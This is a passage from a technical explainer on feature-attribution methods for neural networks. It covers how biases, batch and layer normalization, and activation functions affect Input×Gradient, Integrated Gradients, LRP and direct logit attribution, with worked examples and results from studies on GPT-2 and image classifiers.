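The new network gives the same output and gradients as the old one for every image. But Input×Gradient multiplies those gradients by x + m instead of x, so its scores change.

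IG can change too in the one-neuron network. If we record the first input one unit higher and lower the bias from −1 to −2 to compensate, the input (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) and the output is still 1. Input×Gradient changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and IG with a zero baseline changes from (½, ½) to (⅔, ⅓). Both methods now attribute twice as much to the first input as to the second, only because the first input is recorded on a shifted scale.

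Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, while Input×Gradient, IG with a zero baseline and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave different ones. IG also gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, because the value of black shifted with the data. The black baseline failed when the shift was a checkered pattern instead of a single number, and the pattern appeared in the attribution map. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to force a chosen picture into the attributions.

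How serious this is depends on the baseline. If the baseline is shifted along with the data, IG gives the same scores as before. In the example above, the baseline (1, 0) restores (½, ½). The problem arises when the baseline stays at zero even though zero now represents a different input. Removing the biases does not determine what zero should represent, but it does tie the network to one convention, because a network with no first-layer bias cannot compensate for a shift and would have to learn a different function when trained on the shifted data.

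### The bias inside batch normalization

Deleting the explicit biases from a modern image classifier often leaves the larger ones in place. Batch normalization, a layer that keeps values inside the network in a steady range and so speeds up training, computes

BN(z) = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where the network learns γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of z over the current batch of examples. Afterwards the network uses stored averages, so everything in the formula except z is constant. With s = γ/√(σ² + ε), the layer reduces to

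BN(z) = s·z + (β − sμ)

which is a fixed scaling plus a bias. An engineer can merge it with the layer before, replacing the weights W with sW and the bias b with s(b − μ) + β, and the network's outputs do not change.

For example, a neuron with weight 2 and no bias computes 2x. If batch normalization follows with a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 4, γ = 2 and β = 1, then s = 0.5 and the result is x − 2, so the neuron now has a bias of −2.

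Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, found supporting evidence in a survey of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Setting all biases to zero, including those inside batch normalization, ruined the accuracy of most of the networks. The exceptions were the six without batch normalization, five of which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Their logits shrank by a roughly constant factor, so they became less confident but mostly chose the same classes.

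Batch normalization causes a further problem for LRP, which works through the layers one at a time and can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Input×Gradient and IG depend only on the function a network computes, so merging batch normalization into an adjacent layer does not affect them. LRP's original rules did not cover normalization. According to Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, some earlier work bypassed normalization layers and passed the relevance through unchanged.

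Bypassing batch normalization can assign relevance to the wrong input. Suppose that a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ and batch normalization turns this into −z + 2. The merged neuron is −2x₁ + x₂ + 2, so x₂ raises the output and x₁ lowers it. A common LRP rule passes relevance only through positive weights. If the rule bypasses the normalization layer, it gives all the relevance to x₁, which has the positive weight in z. The same rule gives all the relevance to x₂ when it is applied to the merged neuron.

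Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured how merging affects two LRP variants and a related method on four image classifiers. They used a form of incremental deletion, which is a fair test because the merged and unmerged networks compute the same function. The gains were largest on DenseNet-121, whose many cross-connections make merging harder. The three methods' scores there rose from 0.15, 0.25 and 0.26 to 0.31, 0.33 and 0.33. Scores improved slightly on VGG-16 and showed no improvement to two decimal places on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, one LRP variant's score fell from 0.29 to 0.20, and Pahde and colleagues concluded that the variant's settings suited that network poorly.

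Guillemot and colleagues had earlier judged merged networks by eye, checking whether the maps highlighted the shapes a person would mark. By that standard, which concerns plausibility more than faithfulness, merging improved the maps for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalization, the maps highlighted the whole centre of the image and were unusable with or without merging. Merging also leaves the bias in the network. As Guillemot and colleagues describe it, LRP treats a positive bias as an extra neuron, which takes a share of the relevance that never reaches the pixels.

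### Removing both from the same network

In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues used the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to measure the effect of removing batch normalization and bias terms. Removing batch normalization from an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the score of every attribution method tested, and then removing the remaining biases raised it further for almost all of them. On VGG-16, both steps also improved the scores of almost every method.

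| ResNet-50 version | Top-1 accuracy | After fine-tuning for the test | After fine-tuning, most damaging patch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.12% | 76.92% | 53.97% |
| No batch normalization | 75.81% | 75.14% | 49.34% |
| No batch normalization, no biases | 73.51% | 73.28% | 48.05% |

Before fine-tuning, the first step causes a drop of 0.31 percentage points and the second a drop of 2.30, for a total of 2.6. After fine-tuning, the drops are 1.78 and 1.86, for a total of 3.6. Whether removing batch normalization alone causes only a small drop therefore depends on the training run.

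The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of removing biases from the effect of removing normalization. Taking out batch normalization removes a large set of hidden biases, but it also removes the scaling and changes how the network trains, including how noisy its gradients become. Hesse and colleagues say that the gain from the first step could come from losing either part of the bias or normalization itself. The second step isolates the effect of the biases better because it changes nothing else, but it tests only the biases that remained after the first step.

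As the last column of the table shows, deleting the most damaging patch lowers accuracy by 23 points in the ordinary network, 26 in the version without batch normalization, and 25 in the version with neither batch normalization nor bias terms. Among standard networks, those that rely more on single patches tend to score higher on IDSDS. Some of the gain from removing batch normalization may therefore come from the network treating patches more separately. This does not explain the effect of then removing the bias terms, because reliance on single patches fell slightly after that step.

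Grabska-Barwińska's study comes closer to isolating the biases. It gradually shrank all the biases in trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks to zero while training each network to reproduce its original outputs. In ResNet-50 this included the means and β values in batch normalization, but the scaling factors stayed as they were. VGG-16 recovered its performance completely, and ResNet-50 kept more than 99% of its performance.

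The study then applied Input×Gradient to the activations of every layer as well as to the pixels. For any layer, the activation scores plus the contributions of all later biases add up to the logit. In the ordinary ResNet-50, a photograph of a gazelle produced a logit of 18.3, but the total of the activation scores varied widely between layers and was negative in many of them. In the zero-bias version, every layer's total was 20.2, equal to that network's logit.

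Grabska-Barwińska tested the maps by deleting pixels, starting with the least important, until the network changed its answer, and comparing the amount deleted with what a map from an unrelated image allowed. For ResNet-50, signed maps from the zero-bias version were clearly better at every layer except the pixel level and the last two layers. Unsigned maps from those last two layers gave the best explanations, allowing the deletion of about 10% more of the image than an unrelated map did, compared with 2% for plain gradients. Removing the biases did not change this result, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded that a good explanation need not account for the whole output.

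The results disagree with those from IDSDS partly because the tests differ. IDSDS measures how correctly a method ranks signed patch effects, while deleting the least important pixels until the answer changes mostly measures whether the method finds the object. The networks in Grabska-Barwińska's study had also not been trained on damaged images. In addition, the best maps came from the last layers. Few biases act after those layers, so removing biases could hardly have improved the maps.

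Input×Gradient maps at the pixels did not improve in the zero-bias ResNet-50, even though this is the method that the homogeneity proof supports most. That network kept batch normalization's scaling, so the result is consistent with the view that some of the gain in the IDSDS experiment came from removing normalization rather than biases. An IDSDS test of a similar network would help settle this.

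### Giving the biases their own scores

Srinivas and Fleuret took the opposite approach, which is to keep the biases and attribute part of the output to them. For a ReLU network with biases b₁, b₂ and so on, they proved that

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ

The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so it is homogeneous and its Input×Gradient scores add up to the output. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the inputs receive 1 each and the bias receives −1, for a total of 1.

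In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the full decomposition gives the input a score of 0, while IG gives it 1. The ReLU is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the first constant, and the full decomposition assigns the whole score to that constant. IG instead attributes the change in output as x goes from 0 to 2. Both results are correct for what each method measures, but a user who wants to know which part of the input mattered learns little from a score of 1 on a constant.

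Srinivas and Fleuret argued that a map with one number per input cannot fully describe a linear model, because a model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, counting the intercept. For piecewise linear networks, they proved that in general no such map can both account for the output and stay the same wherever the network applies the same linear function. Integrated gradients (IG) accounts for the output, but its map can change even where the linear function does not. They give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. IG gives (10, 6) at (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), so it ranks x₁ higher at the first point and x₂ higher at the second, although the same formula applies at both. ReLU networks without biases are an exception to the proof, which Srinivas and Fleuret call a corner case. Hesse and colleagues later trained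 such networks on ImageNet.

In a convolutional layer, each bias acts at every position, so its contributions form a map that can be resized to fit the image. FullGrad adds these maps to the Input×Gradient map. When Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the pixels each method ranked least important from ImageNet photographs, VGG-16's output changed less with FullGrad's ranking than with those of Grad-CAM, IG and two other gradient methods. In a remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-100, removing the pixels FullGrad ranked most important lowered accuracy the most.

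The heatmap does not follow the exact formula, however. It uses absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers, so its values no longer add up to the output. A version that kept the signs did better on the task of choosing which pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, but worse on the photograph tests. Sarpong and Commey point out that even the exact version's scores sum to F(x), which includes whatever the biases produce for an all-zero input, while IG's scores sum to the difference between F(x) and the output for the baseline.

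Grabska-Barwińska challenged the role of biases in FullGrad's success. In every layer of VGG-16, maps of activation scores were more accurate than maps of bias scores. Combining activation maps from only the top three layers worked better than a slightly modified FullGrad, and adding pixel-level scores made the combination worse. These results suggest that FullGrad works well because it combines evidence from many layers, and that its exact treatment of biases matters little.

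### Biases in current language models

Many language models already omit biases, for reasons unrelated to attribution. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a popular design and names Llama and Gemma as examples. It cites Chowdhery and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that removing biases made training large models more stable.

Removing biases can hurt performance. The reference models in *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) are based on the Llama design but keep biases in all linear layers. A version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), performed worse without them. This single small-scale test does not show whether the same would happen in a much larger model.

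Omitting the biases also does not give language models the property that Hesse and colleagues proved, because these models use smooth activation functions, attention and layer normalization, none of which scales its output by the same factor as its input. Srinivas and Fleuret's analysis extends to such cases. At a given value z, a smooth activation function φ equals φ′(z)·z + r, where φ′(z) is its slope. The remainder r, which is zero for ReLU, acts as a bias even though the network has no parameter for it.

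Evidence suggests that language models also produce their own constants. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a handful of enormous values inside many models. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values shown for a short sentence were this large. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These large values appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they barely varied with the text.

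Sun and colleagues then changed these values during the model's computation. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average over other texts left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values but almost not at all on how they vary between texts, so they behave like a bias.

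Leaving out ordinary biases is probably not the cause of massive activations, since GPT-2 has these biases and develops massive activations too. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding a different kind of bias directly to the attention mechanism removed the need for them. A method like FullGrad can find a bias parameter because it has its own place in the network, but a massive activation is a constant stored on a token of the text, and attention in the later layers concentrates on that token. A method that scores tokens could therefore give a full stop a high score because the model stores a constant there, even if the full stop's meaning had no influence on the answer.

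## Layer normalization in language models

Language models rarely use batch normalization. Their normalization layers recompute a scale for every token, even after training, so an engineer cannot merge them completely into the neighbouring weights. The scale complicates attribution because it depends on everything the model has computed for that token so far.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token. Each attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and each MLP, a small feed-forward network, reads the list and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the stream is a running sum:

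r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the encoding and each c is what one component added. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns r into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. If nothing came between the two, the direct contribution of a component to a token's logit would be c · u, where u is that token's column of the matrix.

In practice, a normalization layer comes before the unembedding, and others come before the attention layers and MLPs. For a stream x of H numbers, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the two common kinds are

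LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with μ = (1/H) Σ xₕ and σ = √((1/H) Σ (xₕ − μ)²)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/s, with s = √((1/H) Σ xₕ²)

where γ and β are learned and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes RMSNorm as the typical choice in modern large language models.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) explains which parts of these formulas complicate attribution. Multiplying by γ and subtracting the mean are linear steps, and β is a constant, so an engineer can fold all three into the adjacent weights and biases, but not the division by σ or s. Since σ and s depend on the whole stream, a component that makes the stream larger shrinks what every other component contributes.

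### Direct logit attribution and the true effect

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates how much a component adds directly to a token's logit by keeping the scale that the full stream produced. For RMSNorm with γ folded into the unembedding, this is

DLA(c) = (c · u)/s(r)

The true direct effect is the change in the logit when we subtract the component from the final stream and recompute the scale:

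DE(c) = (r · u)/s(r) − ((r − c) · u)/s(r − c)

Both leave out whatever the component does by influencing later components.

Suppose the stream is (3, 4), one component added (3, 0) and another added (0, 4), and the output direction u is (1, 1). The scale is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, so the logit is 7/3.54 = 1.98. DLA gives the first component 3/3.54 = 0.85. But without that component the stream is (0, 4), the scale falls to 2.83, and the logit is 4/2.83 = 1.41, so the component's true effect is 1.98 − 1.41 = 0.57.

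| Score | Component (3, 0) | Component (0, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| True direct effect | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution (DLA) satisfies completeness because its scores sum to the logit, but it ranks the second component above the first even though removing either has the same effect. Input×Gradient does worse because its scores must sum to zero. Doubling the residual stream also doubles the normalization scale, which leaves the logit unchanged, so the logit's slope along the stream's own direction is zero.

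If the scale were fixed at 3.54, removing the first component would lower the logit from 7/3.54 to 4/3.54. This drop of 0.85 would equal the DLA score.

### Removing the layers from GPT-2

Heimersheim tried to hold the scale constant in this way in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The spread σ varies little from token to token, except at the first token of a text and at the marker between documents, where it is much larger. Replacing σ with a constant in all layers at once still broke the model irreparably, but replacing it one layer at a time, with some further training after each step, worked.

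Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the procedure to all four sizes, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. They replaced each layer with

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is the average spread over many tokens, frozen at the moment of replacement. They began with the layers in front of the MLPs, from first to last, and trained for a fixed number of steps after each one so that the model could recover. They then did the same for the layers that feed attention, treating the part that decides where a head looks separately from the part that decides what it copies. The layer before the unembedding came last.

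An auxiliary loss made the process more stable. It adds a penalty of λ times the average of (σₜ − σ̂)² over all tokens, where σₜ is the spread of token t just before the final normalization, σ̂ is the average spread of ordinary tokens, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This pushes the model to give all tokens a similar spread, which makes a single constant a better substitute for σₜ.

The table shows the resulting cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The test texts come from the Pile, a large mixed collection, excluding texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the web pages used for fine-tuning.

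| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, layers kept | Fine-tuned, layers removed | GPU hours for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 26 |

The loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the original models, so the typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token was about 3% to 9% lower. Some of this increase in loss comes from the fine-tuning itself, since the loss was only 0.01 to 0.06 higher than in models that had the same fine-tuning but kept their normalization layers. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gap.

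Whether that drop in performance is small depends on what the model is for. Heimersheim's best altered version of GPT-2 Small had a loss 0.05 higher on the Pile, and he estimated that a model about a fifth smaller, trained with the same compute, would do as badly. He did not expect developers to accept this in a production model, and proposed using the altered models for research.

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution (DLA) with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 text sequences. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error was 58% in the fine-tuned model that kept its normalization layers and 0% in the model without them.

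The zero follows from algebra, as in the worked example, so it would hold for any model with a fixed final scale. DLA measures a head's direct effect exactly in such a model, but that effect can be near zero for a head that matters mainly because later heads use its output. The result also applies to the altered model, which Baroni and colleagues suggest using as a stand-in for the original, but with caution, because the two are similar but not identical internally.

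### Attribution patching did not improve

Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching. Unlike DLA, it estimates a component's total effect, including its effects through later layers. Researchers had widely blamed layer normalization for the method's errors, and the worked example shows why. Changing the stream from (3, 4) to (0, 4) lowers the logit by 0.57, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.14.

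Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation on 480 prompts in which the model must work out who receives something, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where the method was known to perform especially poorly. Removing the normalization layers did not help. The error was on average 0.026 higher without them, and this difference had a standard deviation of 0.082 across the model's layers.

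The two results are compatible. The final normalization is the only nonlinear step on the direct route from a component's output to the logit, so fixing that step makes DLA exact. A patch in an early layer also passes through every later attention pattern and activation function, whose slopes also change. Baroni and colleagues conclude that these other nonlinearities probably limit the method. Their test covered one task and the smallest model, but it is direct evidence that normalization was not the main obstacle.

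### Overconfidence and failures on unfamiliar text

The models without normalization were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The average gap between the model's confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the gap grew much less, from 0.022 to 0.025.

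Direct logit attribution (DLA) can miss mechanisms that work through the division in layer normalization. For example, GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which add large values to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), a token's output direction is (1, 1, 0), and a neuron adds (0, 0, 12). DLA assigns the neuron zero because its output has no overlap with the output direction. But the neuron increases the length of the stream from 5 to 13, so RMSNorm shrinks the logit from 2.42 to 0.93. If no token's output direction uses the third number, every logit shrinks by the same factor, which makes the model less certain but leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged.

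When Baroni and colleagues fixed the output of the top three such neurons at their averages in the original GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by more than 3% while the loss changed by about 0.1%. The same change had no measurable effect in the version without normalization. DLA is exact in that version partly because the model has lost a mechanism that DLA could not describe. However, these neurons don't account for the whole difference between models with and without normalization. Disabling them in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had its normalization layers lowered its entropy to that of the version without them, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

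Removing layer normalization also reduced the unusual behavior at the first token, where language models often store very large constants. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream vector grew to about 3,600, but it stayed between 300 and 500 without normalization. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell less, from 55% to 45%.

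During training, the loss jumped after many of the removals, and some runs never recovered, most often because gradients exploded while Baroni and colleagues were replacing the layers that feed the copying part of attention. Training without the auxiliary loss worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models, and the schedules for Large and XL needed expensive tuning.

The worst failure was that of GPT-2 XL without normalization on the unfiltered Pile, where its average loss was 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a tiny number of texts caused nearly all of the increase in the average. On one source-code file full of tab characters, the loss on individual tokens exceeded a million. The increases of 0.03 to 0.10 reported above therefore exclude the kind of text on which the largest model failed.

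In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) explain mathematically why the last normalization layer is the dangerous one to remove. With that layer in place, the length of the stream does not affect the logits, so training cannot reduce the loss by increasing it. Once the layer is removed, a longer stream produces larger logits. They proved that whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, a small training step on the cross-entropy loss lengthens the stream, so the model can keep reducing its loss just by becoming more confident.

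Their remedy is a penalty that holds the residual stream's scale to a fixed target. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues only keeps the scale similar across tokens, so the common scale can still drift. With the fixed target, a GPT-2 XL with no normalization had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, and one that kept only the final normalization layer had a loss of 2.53.

### Keeping the layer and freezing its scale

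Researchers can also treat the scale as a constant only when they compute attributions, which leaves the model's outputs and capabilities unchanged. DLA does this for the final layer. Versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers do it for every normalization layer during the backward pass, which restores completeness. In the worked example, the scores become 0.85 and 1.13 instead of 0.14 and −0.14.

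*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to repair attribution patching. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts but multiplies it by an LRP coefficient instead of a slope. The table shows how well the scores from attribution patching (first) and relevance patching (second) correlated with those from activation patching on 100 prompts of the same who-receives-it kind.

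| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

These are large gains for no extra computation, although the largest model, Qwen2-7B, still has the weakest correlations. But the frozen scale may not account for most of them, because in the GPT-2 models Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also changed how the calculation handles activation functions. GPT-2's function, GELU, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, which they also treated as a constant. Since Baroni and colleagues saw no improvement from removing normalization alone, the activation rule probably accounts for much of the gain, or the two rules work only in combination.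 Testing each rule separately would show which explanation is correct.

Correlation is also a lenient measure here because it ignores uniform over- or underestimation. Estimates made with a frozen scale can all be too large, as in the worked example, where the true effects are 0.57, and still correlate well with the results of activation patching.

Heimersheim argued that because GPT-2 can adapt to fixed scales, freezing them during analysis probably hides no important behaviour. Later results only partly support this. Freezing does hide the behaviour of confidence neurons, and the 49% error in DLA comes from freezing the final scale in a model that had not adapted to it. Freezing seems safest for finding which components matter, and least safe for measuring how much they matter or explaining why a model is uncertain.

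### Newer removals and replacements

Kanavalau and colleagues used a single shared weight to remove normalization from all the chosen layers together, rather than layer by layer. Each of these layers computes a weighted mix of ordinary normalization and a fixed scaling, and the weight on normalization falls smoothly from 1 to 0. When they kept the final normalization layer, their models had a lower loss on the filtered Pile than Baroni and colleagues' models at all four sizes of GPT-2. The method also worked when training small models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch, though it raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Folding the fixed scalings into the model's weights made text generation up to 1.18 times faster.

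This more stable version has limited benefit for attribution because it keeps the final normalization, the one layer that makes direct logit attribution (DLA) inexact. A researcher who wants exact scores still has to remove that layer, which is riskier.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalization layers from a model the size of GPT-2 Small with modified attention and activation functions. This raised the loss by 0.0087, which probably understates the effect of removal because the model was trained for 5,000 more steps than the comparison model. Without these layers, the difference between two tokens' logits became a linear function of the final stream, so Somani could calculate exactly how far each number in the stream can move before the other token has the higher logit. He proved such limits for a small circuit that picks the matching closing quotation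 mark on 1,280 prompts, after replacing the circuit's attention mechanism with a short program.

All these removals involve GPT-2 or smaller models. The evidence at larger scale concerns a replacement, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Transformers without Normalization*. They noticed that plotting a normalization layer's outputs against its inputs often gives an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flat at the extremes. DyT imitates the curve directly:

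DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

with a learned number α. They trained models of the Llama design with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the final loss was within 0.01 of the RMSNorm versions at every size. Average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were the same.

DyT removes the shared scale, so a component no longer affects entries in the stream that it did not write to. But components that write to the same entry still interact. Suppose α = 1 and two components each add 2 to one entry. The output is tanh(4) = 0.999, and removing either component leaves tanh(2) = 0.964. Each component therefore has a direct effect of 0.035 on an output of almost 1. This is the saturation problem that Integrated Gradients was designed to solve. Baroni and colleagues make a similar objection, that DyT replaces one nonlinear function with another whose role is unclear.

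How often this happens depends on how many values reach the flat parts of the curve. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) measured the share of values with |αx| above 2, where the slope of tanh is below 0.08. In a GPT-2-style model with 64 million parameters, the share was 49% after training on a text collection of 1 million tokens and 23% with 118 million tokens. Attribution through these layers may be easier in models trained on more varied data, but even with 23% of values in this range, the layers are far from linear.

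Verma also found that DyT's effect on performance depends on the amount of training data. In the 64-million-parameter model, DyT lowered validation loss by 27% with 1 million tokens, where it limited memorization, but raised the loss by 19% with 118 million. In a 3.78-billion-parameter model trained on 118 million tokens, it raised the loss by 28%. Two of six small Llama-style runs failed to train, and Verma traced the failures to an interaction between DyT and SwiGLU, the activation function in that design.

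These results are compatible with the success at 7 billion parameters, because Verma's models had fewer than two distinct training tokens per parameter, while Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had about 29. Later work is also divided on the method. *SeeDNorm* (2025) argues that DyT, unlike RMSNorm, cannot adjust its gradients to the size of the input. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) proposes a similar S-shaped function, Derf, that outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA. Derf also flattens at the extremes, so it has the same saturation problem for attribution.

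## Activation functions

The shape of the activation function determines how abruptly a network's gradient changes from one input to the next. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when a ReLU switches on or off, so the ReLUs divide the input space into regions with a constant gradient. At the border between two regions, the output is continuous but the gradient jumps.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons. Apart from a constant factor, it computes

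F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is 3 at (1, −2), (1.5, 0) and (1, 2), but the gradients there are (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An input could move from the first point to the last along a path where the output stays at 3 while the slope for x₂ goes from −1 to 1. In a deep network, a change to an image too small to see can cross many borders where the gradient changes like this. Dombrowski and several of the same colleagues had shown in 2019 that such changes to an image can make its attribution map reproduce any chosen picture while the class scores stay almost the same.

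### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied these jumps in untrained networks to find out why very deep networks were hard to train. Their simplest model mapped one number to one number and had 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the model had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

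The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every ReLU is on. Suppose that each input switches on half the neurons in a layer, and that a quarter of the layer's neurons are on for both of any two inputs. A neuron that is on for the first input is then on for the second with probability ½, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input is active for both with probability 1/2ᴸ. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for 10 layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to (3/4)ᴸ. Combining them with batch normalization and a suitable rescaling slows it to roughly 1/√L.

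Balduzzi and colleagues' proofs about shattering cover only networks with random initial weights, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. Their work gives a reason to expect noisy gradients in ReLU networks, but it doesn't show how much of the noise in a trained network's attribution map comes from shattering.

### Softplus and the curvature bound

Softplus replaces the corner of the ReLU with a curve:

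Softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), and β controls how sharply the curve bends. As x goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the slope rises from 0.38 to 0.62 when β is 1, and from 0.007 to 0.993 when β is 10. As β grows without limit, Softplus becomes ReLU. (Softplus is not zero at zero, so a network that uses it lacks the homogeneity of a bias-free ReLU network.)

Dombrowski and colleagues used this to limit how much an explanation can change. Their argument starts from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each input changes. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then for any two inputs x and y

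‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ H* · ‖x − y‖

H* is therefore the kind of constant that the strict definition of stability requires. For a fully connected Softplus network with L layers, they proved that H* can be taken as

(β/4) · Σₘ ‖W₁‖² … ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ … ‖W_L‖, with m running from 1 to L

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. The factor β/4 is the fastest rate at which the slope of Softplus can change. In a two-layer network where both norms are 2, the bound is (β/4)(8 + 16) = 6β. Halving β halves it, while halving the weights reduces it to β/2, a twelfth of its former value. For ReLU this bound is infinite, because the slope changes instantly. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a separate one for ReLU networks that depends on the weights and the number of borders crossed.

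A small β guarantees a smooth network only if the weights are limited. Softplus with β = 10 is the same function as Softplus with β = 1 with the input multiplied by ten and the output divided by ten, so a network could undo the smoothing by rescaling its weights and biases. In practice, networks trained from scratch with different values of β had similar weight norms.

The table shows results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to each test image, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range of pixel values, and measured the correlation between the gradient maps with and without the noise.

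| Activation function | Test accuracy | Correlation between maps | Size of Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.63% | 0.45 | undefined |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 88.76% | 0.53 | 59.6 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.63 | 28.5 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.36% | 0.67 | 16.8 |

Mild smoothing did not reduce accuracy, but strong smoothing reduced it by about three percentage points. All five networks used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. A ReLU network trained without it reached 85.75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.32, so moderate weight decay improved both. Making weight decay ten times stronger raised the ReLU network's correlation to 0.62 but lowered its accuracy to 86.10%, a slightly worse trade-off than Softplus with β = 1.

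This experiment measured stability under random noise, whereas a deliberate attacker would look for the directions in which the map changes most.

### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

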